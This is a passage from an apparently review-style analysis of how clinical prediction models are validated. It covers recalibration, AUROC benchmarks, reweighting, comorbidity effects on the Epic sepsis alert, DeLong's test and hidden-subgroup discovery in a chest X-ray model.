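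Recalibration converts such scores into usable risks. Otabor and colleagues tried two methods. The first, called a prior shift, needs only the share π of the training data that had the condition:

new log-odds = old log-odds + ln(π / (1 − π))

Suppose 5% of the training ECGs came from patients with a narrowed aortic valve, and the model gives a new patient a risk of 40%. The log-odds of 40% are −0.41 and those of 5% are −2.94. They add up to −3.35, which converts back to a risk of 3.4%. The same calculation lowers a risk of 80% to 17%.

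The table shows average risks in Boston before and after this correction.

| Condition | Patients who had it | Average risk, as released | Average risk, after the shift | AUROC, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pericardial effusion | 0.6% | 38.8% | 2.2% | 0.765 |
| Narrowed aortic valve | 5.1% | 40.4% | 4.6% | 0.783 |
| Weak right ventricle | 5.8% | 35.6% | 11.3% | 0.837 |
| Thickened left ventricle wall | 22.4% | 41.9% | 21.1% | 0.679 |
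| Any structural heart disease | 47.2% | 44.4% | 46.1% | 0.790 |

The shift corrected most of the error without using any Boston scan results. It worked less well for conditions that were more or less common in Boston than in the training data, as seems to be the case for a weak right ventricle.

The second method, Platt scaling, learns two numbers from local patients with known outcomes:

new log-odds = a + b × old log-odds

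Here a raises or lowers all the risks, and b stretches or compresses them. The team split the patients into five parts and adjusted the risks in each part using a and b fitted on the other four. The average risks then matched the real rates almost exactly, and the slopes were at or very near 1. For example, the slope for a thickened wall rose from 0.79 to 1.00. The prior shift could not correct the slope because it only adds a constant.

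Neither method changes AUROC, because both apply the same increasing function to every patient's score, which keeps the ranking the same. If the model ranks a healthy patient above a sick one, recalibration will give both more realistic risks but leave them in the wrong order.

Recalibrating over all ages also leaves most of the age problem in place. For the combined label, b would be about 0.93, the slope over all patients. Dividing the three age slopes by that gives about 0.98, 0.90 and 0.85, so the predicted risks for the over-80s would still be too extreme. Fitting a and b separately in each age band, which Otabor and colleagues did not try, would correct this. Patients would keep their ranking within each band, but the ranking between bands could change, so the overall AUROC might move. The paper also gives no average predicted risk by age band, so it is unclear whether the model overestimates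 or underestimates older patients' risk overall.

### The AUROC that a group of patients allows

In *Assessing Discriminative Performance at External Validation of Clinical Prediction Models*, Nieboer, van der Ploeg and Steyerberg (2016) compare a model's AUROC in new patients to two benchmarks.

The model-based AUROC is the score the model would get on the new patients if its predicted risks were exactly right. To compute it, a tester simulates an outcome for each patient from the predicted risk, so that a patient with a 30% risk becomes sick in 30% of the simulations. The tester then calculates the AUROC of the predicted risks against the simulated outcomes and averages it over at least 100 rounds. The refitted AUROC is the score after the model's weights are estimated again on the new patients, and it shows how well the same inputs could rank them.

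The team tested this on simulated patients and on a model that predicts death within six months of a brain injury.

| | Original AUROC | AUROC in new patients | Model-based | Refitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation: patients more alike, predictor works as before | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Simulation: patients more varied, predictor weaker | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Brain injury, SLIN trial | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
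| Brain injury, HIT II trial | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.73 |

In the top row, the AUROC dropped by 0.04 although the model was still correct. In the second row, the model's risks had become wrong, but the AUROC didn't change because the patients were more varied. The model had similar scores in the two trials, but in SLIN it did about as well as was possible with its patients, while in HIT II it did much worse than was possible.

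The model-based AUROC treats the model's own predicted risks as the truth, so the benchmark is too high for an overconfident model. Refitting needs enough patients from the group. With too few, the refitted model will look better than it is unless it is tested on new patients. Refitting also shows only what the same kind of model can do with the same inputs. The Dutch sleep study in effect did a refit when it trained a network on apnoea patients alone, and the unchanged score suggested that those patients are harder to stage.

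*The calibrated model-based concordance improved assessment of discriminative ability in patient clusters* adds the calibration slope to the method. It computes the benchmark once with the model's own risks and once with risks corrected using the slope and intercept in the new patients. The difference between the two benchmarks is the loss that occurs when scores are more weakly linked to the outcome than the model assumes.

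EchoNext-Mini's published figures are enough for a rough version of this calculation. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width in sick and healthy patients, the AUROC and slope in each age band determine the spread of the scores. With that spread, the AUROC would have been about 0.79 in the under-65s and 0.78 in both the middle band and the over-80s if the model's predicted risks had been correct.

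| | Under 65 | 80 and over | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated AUROC if the risks were right | 0.791 | 0.776 | 0.015 |
| Actual AUROC | 0.773 | 0.732 | 0.041 |

By this estimate, the narrower range of scores in older patients accounts for a little over a third of the gap. The rest is associated with a weaker link between scores and disease in older patients. Case mix alone can't produce that weaker link, because correct risks have a slope of 1 in any group of patients. Otabor and colleagues' preferred explanation is therefore incomplete, at least for the model's risks.

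A separate question is whether a better model could rank patients over 80 more accurately. The ECG may contain less information about structural disease at that age, in which case a refitted model would also score about 0.73. The Boston data include more than 11,000 patients over 80, which should be enough to find out.

### Reweighting one group to resemble another

Reweighting compares groups after giving them the same mix of patients. Suppose a model is right about 90% of patients without earlier heart trouble and 70% of those with it, whatever their age. If 20% of younger patients and 60% of older patients have had heart trouble, accuracy is 86% in the younger group and 78% in the older group. Counting the younger patients with heart trouble more heavily, until they make up 60% of their group, lowers that group's accuracy to 78% as well. The difference in patient mix then explains the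 whole gap. If the older group had still scored lower, the remaining gap would need another explanation.

Pfohl and colleagues weight every patient in the population by how likely someone with the same features is to belong to the subgroup. They then subtract the weighted score from the subgroup's actual score. A result near zero means the chosen features account for the gap between the subgroup's score and the population's.

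What a matched comparison shows depends on what the tester matches on. Matching on the inputs, such as ECG measurements, fully explains a gap only if patients with the same inputs have the same risk in every group. Matching on the outcome works only if the disease looks the same in every group and the model doesn't use group membership. Matching on the model's risk score checks calibration, which is whether a given score corresponds to the same actual risk in every group.

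The main weakness of reweighting is that a poor model can pass. In the example above, accuracy might be 70% in patients with heart trouble because the training data contained few of them. Reweighting would still attribute the whole gap to the mix of patients, although more training data might have closed it. Pfohl and colleagues warn about this, and they developed their theory mainly for models that already fit the data as well as possible.

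Age bands cause a further problem because they don't overlap. EchoNext-Mini uses age as an input, and no patient under 65 has the same age as one over 80, so patients in these two groups can't be matched on all the inputs. Pfohl and colleagues show that when groups are this separate, matching on the inputs appears to explain any gap, whatever caused it. A tester could leave age out of the matching, but would then compare younger and older patients with similar ECGs, who may well have different risks.

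Other methods split a drop in performance into parts. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) compares two populations on the kinds of patient that occur in both. Differences in error among those shared patients come from a changed link between inputs and outcome, and the rest of the drop comes from the change in patients. This method also requires overlap, and the result depends on how the tester defines the shared patients. *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (2024) splits the drop more finely, into parts for baseline variables, the remaining inputs, and the outcome, and estimates how much particular variables contribute.

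### A prognosis model

Shafiq, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Multimodal Language Model with Heterogeneous Evidence Integration for Clinical Prognosis*, built PRISM, which combines ECGs with 470 other measurements to answer 1,443 yes-or-no questions about emergency patients, such as whether they will die within a week or need intensive care. They calculate calibration error by sorting the predictions into ten equal groups and averaging the distance between predicted and actual rates.

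| Age | Share of "yes" answers | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 26.5% | 0.928 | 0.096 |
| 40 to 54 | 41.6% | 0.924 | 0.115 |
| 55 to 69 | 52.2% | 0.897 | 0.138 |
| 70 to 84 | 56.5% | 0.887 | 0.136 |
| 85 and over | 59.9% | 0.868 | 0.173 |

Case mix could explain all of the 0.059 drop in AUROC. Shafiq and colleagues found that subgroups with more positive cases tended to have lower AUROCs (a correlation of −0.78, leaving out one ethnic group with an unusual result). They consider this consistent with case mix but not proof of it. The drop itself is uncertain, since the 40-to-54s and the over-85s are the only two age bands whose intervals don't overlap.

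Case mix less easily explains the growing calibration error, because a model that predicts risks correctly is well calibrated in any group. It can still increase the measured error if older patients more often have scores in a range where the model is already wrong. The size of the errors also depends on the test set, which had roughly equal numbers of positive and negative cases for each question, so Shafiq and colleagues caution against treating them as the errors a hospital would see. Calibration slopes by age would help to separate these possibilities.

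The decline resembles EchoNext-Mini's, but the two results aren't independent. PRISM's test patients also come from MIMIC-IV, so both studies use data from the same Boston hospital.

### A diabetes model

Pall, Yadav and colleagues (2026) found the largest gap, in *Comprehensive Evaluation of Machine Learning for Type 2 Diabetes Risk Prediction*. They trained a model on 15,685 participants in a US health survey, using eight inputs that don't require a blood test, such as age, body mass index and exercise. They then tested it on nearly 1.3 million people from a US telephone survey. The AUROC was 0.742 at ages 18 to 39, 0.728 at 40 to 59 and 0.607 at 60 and over. They describe this as severe bias.

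Age was the model's most influential input, but it is much less useful for telling patients apart within an age band. This is also true of the younger bands, so it can't fully explain why the oldest band scores 0.135 lower than the youngest. Either the over-60s must also be more alike in their other risk factors, or the inputs must predict diabetes less well at that age.

Case mix could in principle explain the entire gap, because older people's risks may be similar enough to make them hard to tell apart. Pall and colleagues put the rate of diabetes in older people at 25% to 30%. At 25%, a perfectly calibrated model would have an AUROC of about 0.61 if two-thirds of older people had risks between roughly 18% and 33%. A model with eight simple inputs might well not separate them any better. The study's published results include neither the spread of predicted risks nor the calibration in each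 age band, so readers can't check this explanation.

Differences in measurement are another possible cause. The training survey identified diabetes from blood tests and self-reports, while the telephone survey only asked people whether a doctor had diagnosed it. The telephone survey therefore records someone with undiagnosed diabetes as not having it, and a model that correctly gives this person a high risk scores lower. The surveys also seem to have measured exercise differently, since 25% of people were active in one and 76% in the other. Pall and colleagues suggest that errors in self-reported health may be larger in older people.

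Some of the paper's statistics are also inconsistent with each other. The AUROC intervals for men (0.721 to 0.725) and women (0.710 to 0.714) don't overlap, yet the paper reports no significant difference between them (p = 0.142). This is a reason to treat the 0.607 with some caution.

Pall and colleagues propose training separate models for younger and older people, among other remedies. The existing training survey data is enough for a first test, which would fit a model to the participants over 60 and compare its AUROC with the general model's on other people of that age. If the two scored about the same, a separate model would help little, and better inputs such as a blood test would be the more promising way to identify older people with diabetes.

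## A sepsis alert in hospitals with sicker patients

Older patients tend to have more comorbidities, meaning diseases besides the one in question, and a model may perform worse on older patients partly for that reason. Some of the best-known evidence on comorbidity concerns alerts for sepsis, a condition in which the body's reaction to an infection damages its own organs. A widely used sepsis alert from the health-records company Epic Systems did worse in hospitals whose patients had more illnesses. This finding doesn't establish whether the alert does worse in the patients who have those illnesses, which is harder to determine.

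### Counting other illnesses

The simplest measure of comorbidity is a count of diseases. Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *In-Hospital Stroke Risk-State Classification from PPG-Derived Hemodynamic Features*, counted five: hypertension, diabetes, high blood fats, chronic kidney disease and narrowed heart arteries. They grouped patients as low (none), medium (one or two) or high (three or more).

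The Charlson index (1987) weights 19 conditions by how strongly each predicted death within a year. Uncomplicated diabetes has a weight of 1 and metastatic cancer has a weight of 6. The Elixhauser index instead records which categories of illness appear among a patient's diagnosis codes. Its current version has 38 categories, according to *Explainable Retrospective Sepsis Classification Based on Elixhauser Comorbidity Groups* (Wu, Lee and colleagues, 2026).

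The measures can disagree about which of two patients is sicker:

| | Hypertension, diabetes, high blood fats | Diabetes, chronic lung disease, metastatic cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Tally of the five diseases | 3 (high) | 1 (medium) |
| Charlson index | 1 | 8 |
| Elixhauser categories | 2 | 3 |

Measures that rely on diagnosis codes also depend on coding habits. A hospital that codes thoroughly will appear to have sicker patients than one that doesn't, even if their patients are identical.

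A comorbidity index is also a poor guide to how ill someone is today. In *Comparative performance of APACHE II, SOFA, and Charlson Comorbidity Index*, the Charlson index predicted death among sepsis patients with an AUROC of 0.667. In the 116 patients with septic shock, the most severe form, its AUROC was 0.423, indistinguishable from chance. Those who died averaged 4.03 on the index and survivors 4.05.

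### How comorbidity can hurt a sepsis model

Other illnesses can imitate the signs of sepsis. Kidney disease raises creatinine, a waste product that also builds up when sepsis damages the kidneys, and chemotherapy changes the white cell count. *Service-Specific Heterogeneity in Sepsis Variable Significance and Machine Learning Model Performance* compared nine services of one hospital. In the emergency department, 95.1% of the clinical variables differed significantly between patients with and without sepsis, but in intensive care only 37.7% did. Creatinine, white cells and the inflammation marker CRP failed to separate the two groups in some services. (The percentages also depend on how many patients each service had, because small groups yield fewer significant results.)

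Comorbidity also changes what clinicians measure. A blood test ordered for a previously healthy patient may mean that a doctor suspects an infection, while a cancer patient may have the same test every day. This matters if a model relies on doctors' suspicions. According to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), the Epic model did no better than chance when researchers used only data from before patients had tests or treatment.

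The training data may also contain too few patients with a given illness. Wu and colleagues trained separate sepsis models for 27 groups based on the Elixhauser categories, and many of the models reached an AUROC above 0.80. But their data may include measurements from after the sepsis diagnosis, which would make the task easier. And because each group had its own model, the scores don't measure how a single alert would perform across all the groups.

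### The first version in nine hospitals

Patrick Lyons and colleagues published the nine-hospital study of the Epic model as a letter in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in 2023. The study covered more than 800,000 patient encounters from January 2020 to June 2022, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. The model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more patients with several illnesses and more cancer patients. The team suggested that sepsis may be hard to tell apart from other problems in sicker patients, and that such models may be most useful in hospitals with less severe cases.

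Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026) obtained the figures for each hospital from Lyons's team and reported them in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*. The table lists the hospitals in order of sepsis rate.

| Hospital | Encounters | Sepsis rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 97,996 | 12.1% | 0.56 |
| A | 233,875 | 12.0% | 0.54 |
| E | 74,963 | 8.2% | 0.70 |
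| D | 64,154 | 7.7% | 0.69 |
| F | 54,206 | 7.2% | 0.69 |
| H | 33,958 | 6.5% | 0.60 |
| G | 40,571 | 5.2% | 0.66 |
| I | 34,065 | 4.8% | 0.72 |
| C | 172,929 | 4.0% | 0.72 |

The correlation between sepsis rate and AUROC is −0.80, but most of it comes from hospitals A and B. Among the other seven hospitals it is −0.21, and hospital H has a low AUROC with a middling sepsis rate. The results are therefore better described as the model nearly failing in two hospitals with a lot of sepsis than as a steady decline in AUROC as the sepsis rate rises.

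The list doesn't include comorbidity or cancer figures, so the same check isn't possible for those. The three hospital traits probably go together, since a large referral centre is likely to have more cancer, more chronic illness and more sepsis. Nine hospitals are too few to tell which trait matters, or whether all three reflect some other difference between the hospitals.

### The current version

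Epic released a second version of its sepsis alert in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it in four US health systems after each had fine-tuned it on its own past patients. The new version did better than the old one in all four, with AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.92 compared with 0.65 to 0.84 on the same patients.

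| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | One academic referral centre | One academic referral centre | Six academic and community hospitals | One safety-net hospital |
| Sepsis rate | 5.9% | 7.1% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
| Sepsis cases that began in the emergency department | 39% | 44% | 72% | 60% |
| Median stay (days) | 0.9 | 1.25 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Median number of scores per patient | 93 | 83 | 16 | 11 |
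| AUROC, one score per patient | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| AUROC, every score counted | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.83 |

The two referral centres again have more sepsis and lower AUROCs when each patient counts once. Fine-tuning on local patients did not remove the difference, so the model's unfamiliarity with those patients is unlikely to be the whole cause. Wong and colleagues didn't test the model without fine-tuning, so we don't know how much of the gap fine-tuning closed. They suggest that sepsis is harder to predict when it starts during a hospital stay than when patients arrive with it.

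The AUROC also depends on how the scores are evaluated. The model produces a new score every 15 minutes, and evaluators usually judge each patient by the highest one before sepsis begins. A patient without sepsis who stays for a week has many more chances to get a high score than one who goes home after five hours, which could lower the AUROC in hospitals with long stays. In the bottom row of the table, where every score counts separately and the model had to predict sepsis at any point in the rest of the stay, Oregon overtakes Emory. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, found an even larger effect in 31,951 hospitalisations, with an AUROC of 0.86 per patient and 0.62 per score.

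The new version seems to depend less on doctors' suspicions. When Wong and colleagues used only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, a body-fluid culture or a lactate test, AUROC fell by 0.01 to 0.03. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, found a much larger fall, from 0.89 to 0.75, when they used only scores from before the first lactate order.

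Hospitals also can't use each other's alert thresholds. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan had to set its threshold at a score of 14 and Emory at 37. With each of the four systems set to catch 60% of cases, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis.

### From hospitals to patients

A pattern across hospitals need not hold across patients. Statisticians call the assumption that it does the ecological fallacy. In this invented example, the alert catches more of the sepsis cases in patients with several illnesses than in other patients, in both hospitals:

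| | Hospital 1 | Hospital 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of sepsis patients with several illnesses | 20% | 60% |
| Cases caught among them | 78% | 54% |
| Cases caught among the others | 68% | 44% |
| Cases caught overall | 70% | 50% |

Hospital 2 has sicker patients and a worse result, but the cause is something that lowers its results for all patients, such as slow blood tests or more sepsis that starts on the wards. Researchers who saw only the top and bottom rows would wrongly attribute the difference to comorbidity.

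Performance can also vary widely between patients but almost not at all between hospitals. Dutta and colleagues trained the current Epic model on about 250,000 encounters from Mass General Brigham, a Massachusetts health system, then ran it in the system's nine hospitals without showing clinicians the scores.

| | Encounters | Sepsis rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| **By type of hospital** | | | |
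| Academic | 85,513 | 3.9% | 0.88 |
| Community | 101,766 | 2.3% | 0.90 |
| Critical access (very small) | 11,215 | 0.9% | 0.89 |
| **By urgency on arrival** | | | |
| Immediate | 1,245 | 18.2% | 0.74 |
| Emergent | 53,647 | 5.0% | 0.86 |
| Urgent | 96,182 | 1.8% | 0.88 |
| Less urgent | 25,534 | 0.1% | 0.95 |

Urgency on arrival measures how ill patients are that day, not their chronic diseases, so this doesn't settle how comorbidity affects how well the alert works. But it shows that the alert's average performance at a hospital can reveal little about its performance for the sickest patients there.

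The mix of visits may be another reason for the differences between hospitals. About two-thirds of the encounters in the same data were emergency visits that ended with the patient going home. AUROC was 0.92 in those visits, 0.75 in patients admitted from the emergency department, and 0.89 over all encounters. The overall figure is probably high because most people who go home are easy to rank below those with sepsis. A hospital with many short visits will therefore tend to have a higher AUROC. This may explain part of the lead of Emory and MetroHealth, where the median stay was about five hours.

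A direct test of comorbidity would need each patient's model scores with their times, the time sepsis began, the hospital, and a comorbidity index based only on diagnoses from before the admission. Sepsis can cause kidney failure, and if coders list that as a comorbidity, patients with sepsis will appear to have been sicker before they were admitted. An analyst could then compare AUROC between patients with few and many comorbidities within each hospital, and average the gaps over hospitals. Lyons's nine hospitals had enough cases for this, with about 28,000 sepsis encounters at Hospital A alone.

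### A stroke model scored by number of illnesses

Liu and colleagues sorted individual patients by comorbidity. Their model uses the pulse signal from a light sensor on the skin to distinguish the last four to six hours before a recorded stroke from earlier hours in the same patient. They trained it on 176 intensive-care patients in Boston and tested it on 154 emergency patients at Stanford. F1 was 0.968 in the low-comorbidity group, 0.943 in the medium group and 0.946 in the high group. The gap by age was larger, with an F1 of 0.981 in younger patients and 0.938 in older patients.

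These F1 scores are weak evidence that the model works equally well whatever a patient's comorbidities. Between 69% and 84% of the Stanford recordings came from the warning period, depending on its length, so a model that always gave a warning would have an F1 of 0.81 to 0.91. Everyone in the test had a stroke, so the scores can't show whether comorbidity causes false alarms in people who don't have one. The groups were also small. The 154 patients had 159 cases of the five diseases between them, so at most 53 people can have had three or more.

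The Stanford results also contradict each other. With a six-hour warning period, the model reportedly found 98% of the warning recordings with a precision of 99.8%, which implies false alarms on about 1% of the other recordings. Any model with those results has an AUROC of at least 0.96, but the paper reports 0.71. Liu and colleagues argue that a high F1 and a modest AUROC are compatible, which is true of their Boston results but not of the Stanford results.

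### Testing the difference between two AUROCs

Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Development and validation of a cardiometabolic multimorbidity prediction model*, reported AUROCs with intervals, so readers can check their comparison. They used a national survey of Chinese adults aged 45 and over. The model predicts who will have at least two of five conditions within five years: hypertension, diabetes, abnormal blood fats, stroke and heart disease. Nobody had more than one at the start.

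| Validation group | People | AUROC (95% interval) | Gap | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of the five conditions | 777 | 0.737 (0.676–0.799) | | |
| One condition | 824 | 0.699 (0.662–0.737) | 0.038 | 0.301 |
| Aged 60 or under | 884 | 0.765 (0.728–0.802) | | |
| Over 60 | 733 | 0.705 (0.660–0.750) | 0.060 | 0.046 |

The p-values come from DeLong's test. For each person who developed the outcome, the test takes the share of unaffected people whom the model ranked lower. The average of these shares is the AUROC, and their spread shows how much it would change with a different sample of affected people. The test does the same for the unaffected people and combines the two spreads into a standard error (SE). For two separate groups of people,

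z = (AUROC₁ − AUROC₂) / √(SE₁² + SE₂²)

The 95% intervals in the table imply standard errors of 0.031 for people with no condition and 0.019 for those with one. The denominator is therefore about 0.037, so z is 0.038 / 0.037 ≈ 1.03. If there were no real gap, chance would produce a z at least this far from zero about 30% of the time, which matches the reported p-value.

The 95% interval for the gap in the model's performance between the two groups runs from about −0.03 to 0.11, which includes both zero and a gap almost twice as large as the one for age. Li and colleagues call the performance "statistically comparable", but a study of this size would detect a true gap of 0.06 less than 40% of the time. To show that the groups are practically equal, the researchers would need a different test, in which they decide in advance what gap is too small to matter, say 0.05, and then show that the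 whole interval lies between −0.05 and 0.05. Halving the width of the interval would take about four times as many people.

The age result is also uncertain, since a p-value of 0.046 would not remain significant after correction for even two tests. The data therefore don't show that age matters and comorbidity doesn't.

Another problem with the comparison by existing disease is that the prediction task differs between the two groups. People with no condition must develop two to count as cases, while people with one need only one more.

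DeLong's test can detect much smaller differences when both models are scored on the same people, because it then subtracts twice the covariance of the two AUROCs (how much they vary together) under the square root. When Li and colleagues dropped two inputs, the AUROC on the same 1,617 people fell from 0.741 to 0.732. That drop of 0.009 was significant (p = 0.021), although the gap of 0.038 between separate groups was not.

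A very large sample has a similar effect. In *External validation and adaptation of the Computational Barthel Index Tool*, Ngana, Wojtusiak and colleagues (2026) used data on 843,836 people to test models that estimate whether nursing-home residents need help with nine daily activities, such as eating and walking. Averaged over the nine activities, AUROC was 0.710 in residents without cancer and 0.672 in those with it. This gap of 0.038 is the same as in the Chinese study, but here the difference was significant for every activity. A second set of models, which also used an earlier assessment of the resident, predicted needs three months ahead with average AUROCs of 0.734 without cancer and 0.735 with it. Those differences were also significant for all nine activities, so Ngana and colleagues advise judging the gaps by their size as well as their p-values.

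## Chest X-ray groups that no one had labelled

Testers could measure the gaps between age bands, illnesses and hospitals because someone had recorded those features. A model can also fail on patients who share an unrecorded feature, such as a type of image or a device in the chest. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) describes an automatic search for such groups. The researchers trained a network to recognise cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart, in chest X-rays from Stanford Hospital, and tested it on 22,281 images. The dataset, CheXpert Plus, has unusually detailed notes on patients and images, so they could compare the groups their method found with groups defined by recorded features.

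### Ordinary groups first

The model calls an image positive if it puts the probability of an enlarged heart above 50%.

| | Images | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 22,281 | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| Up to age 60 | 10,032 | 0.91 | 0.51 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| Over 60 | 12,229 | 0.84 | 0.45 | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| Beam from behind (PA) | 2,960 | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
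| Beam from the front (AP) | 16,032 | 0.87 | 0.46 | 0.94 | 0.85 |
| Black patients | 1,164 | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| Body mass index over 40 | 711 | 0.81 | 0.47 | 0.91 | 0.83 |

These figures imply that about 15% of the images had the cardiomegaly label, so a program that always answered no would be 85% accurate. The model's accuracy is only slightly higher, at 87%, and it misses more than half of the enlarged hearts.

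The model scores lower in older patients on every measure, but roughly half of the 0.07 gap in accuracy is due to a difference in prevalence. Enlarged hearts are more common after 60 (in about 17% of images, against 10%), and the model is much worse at detecting them than at recognising normal hearts. Even with the younger group's sensitivity and specificity, its accuracy in the older group would have been only about 0.875.

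AUROC is 0.05 lower in the older group, and prevalence can't explain that gap. Bissoto and colleagues report only one significant AUROC difference in the study, in a group their method discovered. This is hard to reconcile with the age bands, whose AUROC intervals (0.87 to 0.89 and 0.82 to 0.84) don't overlap.

### How the method finds groups

The method simplifies an earlier one, DOMINO. It relies on a second model, CLIP, which was trained on ordinary pictures and text rather than specifically on cardiomegaly.

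CLIP turns each X-ray into a list of numbers, and images that look alike get similar lists. The team shortens these lists with a standard technique and adds the cardiomegaly model's own prediction for each image. An algorithm then sorts the images into 15 groups, a number the team chose in advance. It assumes that each group has a typical range of features and a typical range of predictions, and it adjusts these ranges until they fit the images as well as possible. For each image, the fit is

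ln Σ P(group) × P(features | group) × P(prediction | group)^γ

where the sum runs over the 15 groups. The exponent γ sets how much the predictions count. If γ is 0, the last factor is always 1 and only the look of the image matters.

The original DOMINO also used the true labels. Bissoto and colleagues left them out so that the method can run on new patients who have not been diagnosed yet. They fitted the groups on 22,263 separate validation images, then assigned the test images to those groups.

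The last step is to describe each group. For every recorded feature, the team compares its share inside the group (p₁) with its share outside (p₂), using a measure called Cohen's h:

h = 2 arcsin √p₁ − 2 arcsin √p₂

They keep features with a significant difference and an h of at least 0.3 in either direction. A feature found in 50% of the group's images and 35% of the other images just passes. A group described as "males" therefore has a higher proportion of men than the other images, but it may still contain many women.

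The team tested the method on known groups by adding two marks to the X-rays, bright vertical lines and a hospital tag. In the training data, each mark appeared in 80% of positive images and 20% of negative ones, so the model could use the marks as a shortcut. The method separated the four combinations of marks with little mixing. It also exposed large performance gaps that a tester who knew of only one mark would have missed. But the marks were strong cues by design, so the test gives little evidence of how well the method handles subtle ones.

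### The 15 groups

The groups in the real data had between 223 and 4,354 images. Accuracy ranged from 0.61 to 0.92, sensitivity from 0.10 to 0.98 and AUROC from 0.67 to 0.89. The table shows ten of these groups, with the features that were unusually common in each.

| Group | Unusually common | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A5 | Positive predictions | 0.61 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.67 |
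| A10 | Positive predictions, PA, pacemakers, Pacific Islanders | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| A9 | Positive predictions, women, support devices | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| A13 | Images from the side | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| A1 | Images from the side, healthy people, men | 0.91 | 0.44 | 0.97 | 0.87 |
| A4 | Support devices | 0.89 | 0.39 | 0.96 | 0.87 |
| A14 | Support devices | 0.91 | 0.15 | 0.98 | 0.82 |
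| A0 | High body mass index, men | 0.89 | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| A11 | Negative predictions | 0.90 | 0.17 | 0.97 | 0.79 |
| A7 | PA | 0.92 | 0.44 | 0.96 | 0.89 |

The groups differed most in how the X-rays were taken. Side views clustered together, as did images with the same beam direction, which matters because an AP (front-to-back) image magnifies the heart. Support devices such as tubes and lines also defined several groups. Demographics mattered less. Sex had a mild influence on five groups, and only one ethnic category stood out in any group.

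Some differences remain unexplained. A4 and A14 both have many support devices, but the model finds 39% of the enlarged hearts in one and 15% in the other. A radiologist would have to look at the images to find out how else the groups differ.

The groups also depend on the second model, CLIP. When the team replaced it with BiomedCLIP, which learned from biomedical images and text, the gaps were about the same size but the groups had different descriptions. Four involved lung disease, which had defined none of the original groups. One had unusually many older patients, and the link with body mass index disappeared. The 15 groups are therefore one of many ways to divide up the chest X-ray model's performance.

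### Are the hidden gaps larger?

Bissoto and colleagues conclude that discovered groups reveal larger gaps than recorded features do. They argue that prevalence can't fully explain this, because sensitivity, specificity and AUROC, which don't depend on prevalence, also varied widely. That argument holds only if the groups were formed without using the predictions, but these groups were formed using them.

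A5 shows the problem, because it consists almost entirely of images that the model called positive. In a group made up only of positive calls, the model gets every enlarged heart right and every normal heart wrong, so sensitivity is 1 and specificity is 0, whoever the patients are. Accuracy is then the share of positive calls that are correct. Over the whole test set, the model made about 2,700 positive calls, and roughly 58% were correct, so a random sample of them would have about the same accuracy as A5's 0.61. The narrow range of predictions in A5 also lowers its AUROC.

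Without A5, accuracy ranges from 0.76 to 0.92 across the discovered groups, only slightly wider than the 0.80 to 0.94 across the ordinary groups. AUROC ranges from 0.77 to 0.89 across the discovered groups and from 0.82 to 0.91 across the ordinary ones. Sensitivity still varies much more across the discovered groups (0.10 to 0.77) than across the ordinary ones (0.39 to 0.60), but here too the predictions helped to form the groups. Grouping images with low predictions, as in A11, lowers sensitivity, and grouping images with high predictions raises it.

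The discovered groups are also more likely to show large gaps because they are smaller. The largest ordinary group, frontal images, makes up 85% of the test set, so its results can't differ much from the average. A smaller group can differ more, either because the model really performs differently on it or by chance. The sensitivity of 0.10 in A0, for example, has an interval of about ±0.10, which is consistent with the model finding three or four of around 35 enlarged hearts. After correction for the number of comparisons, accuracy still differed significantly from the rest of the test set in 11 of the 15 discovered groups and 8 of the 17 ordinary ones.

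A fairer test would set γ to 0, so that the groups depended only on how the images looked, and compare these groups with ordinary groups of similar size, such as combinations of age and beam direction. Large gaps that remained would be much stronger evidence of hidden weaknesses.

The descriptions can also mislead. Bissoto and colleagues suggest manual assessment for patients who resemble group A0, men with a high body mass index (BMI). But the model's sensitivity was 0.47 among all patients with a BMI over 40, the same as among patients overall. Sensitivity was 0.17 in the BiomedCLIP group with many older patients, but 0.45 among all patients over 60. The low sensitivity is specific to the images in these groups. A clinic that flagged every heavy or elderly patient would review many people for whom the model works no worse than usual, or only slightly worse.

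### Retraining with a hidden group

The team also tested whether a discovered group can help repair a model. They chose A10, where they had noticed many pacemakers. People with pacemakers often have heart disease, so a model may learn to treat the device as a sign of an enlarged heart. They retrained the network with groupDRO, which minimises the error of the worst-scoring group instead of the average error. The only group information they used was whether each image belonged to A10.

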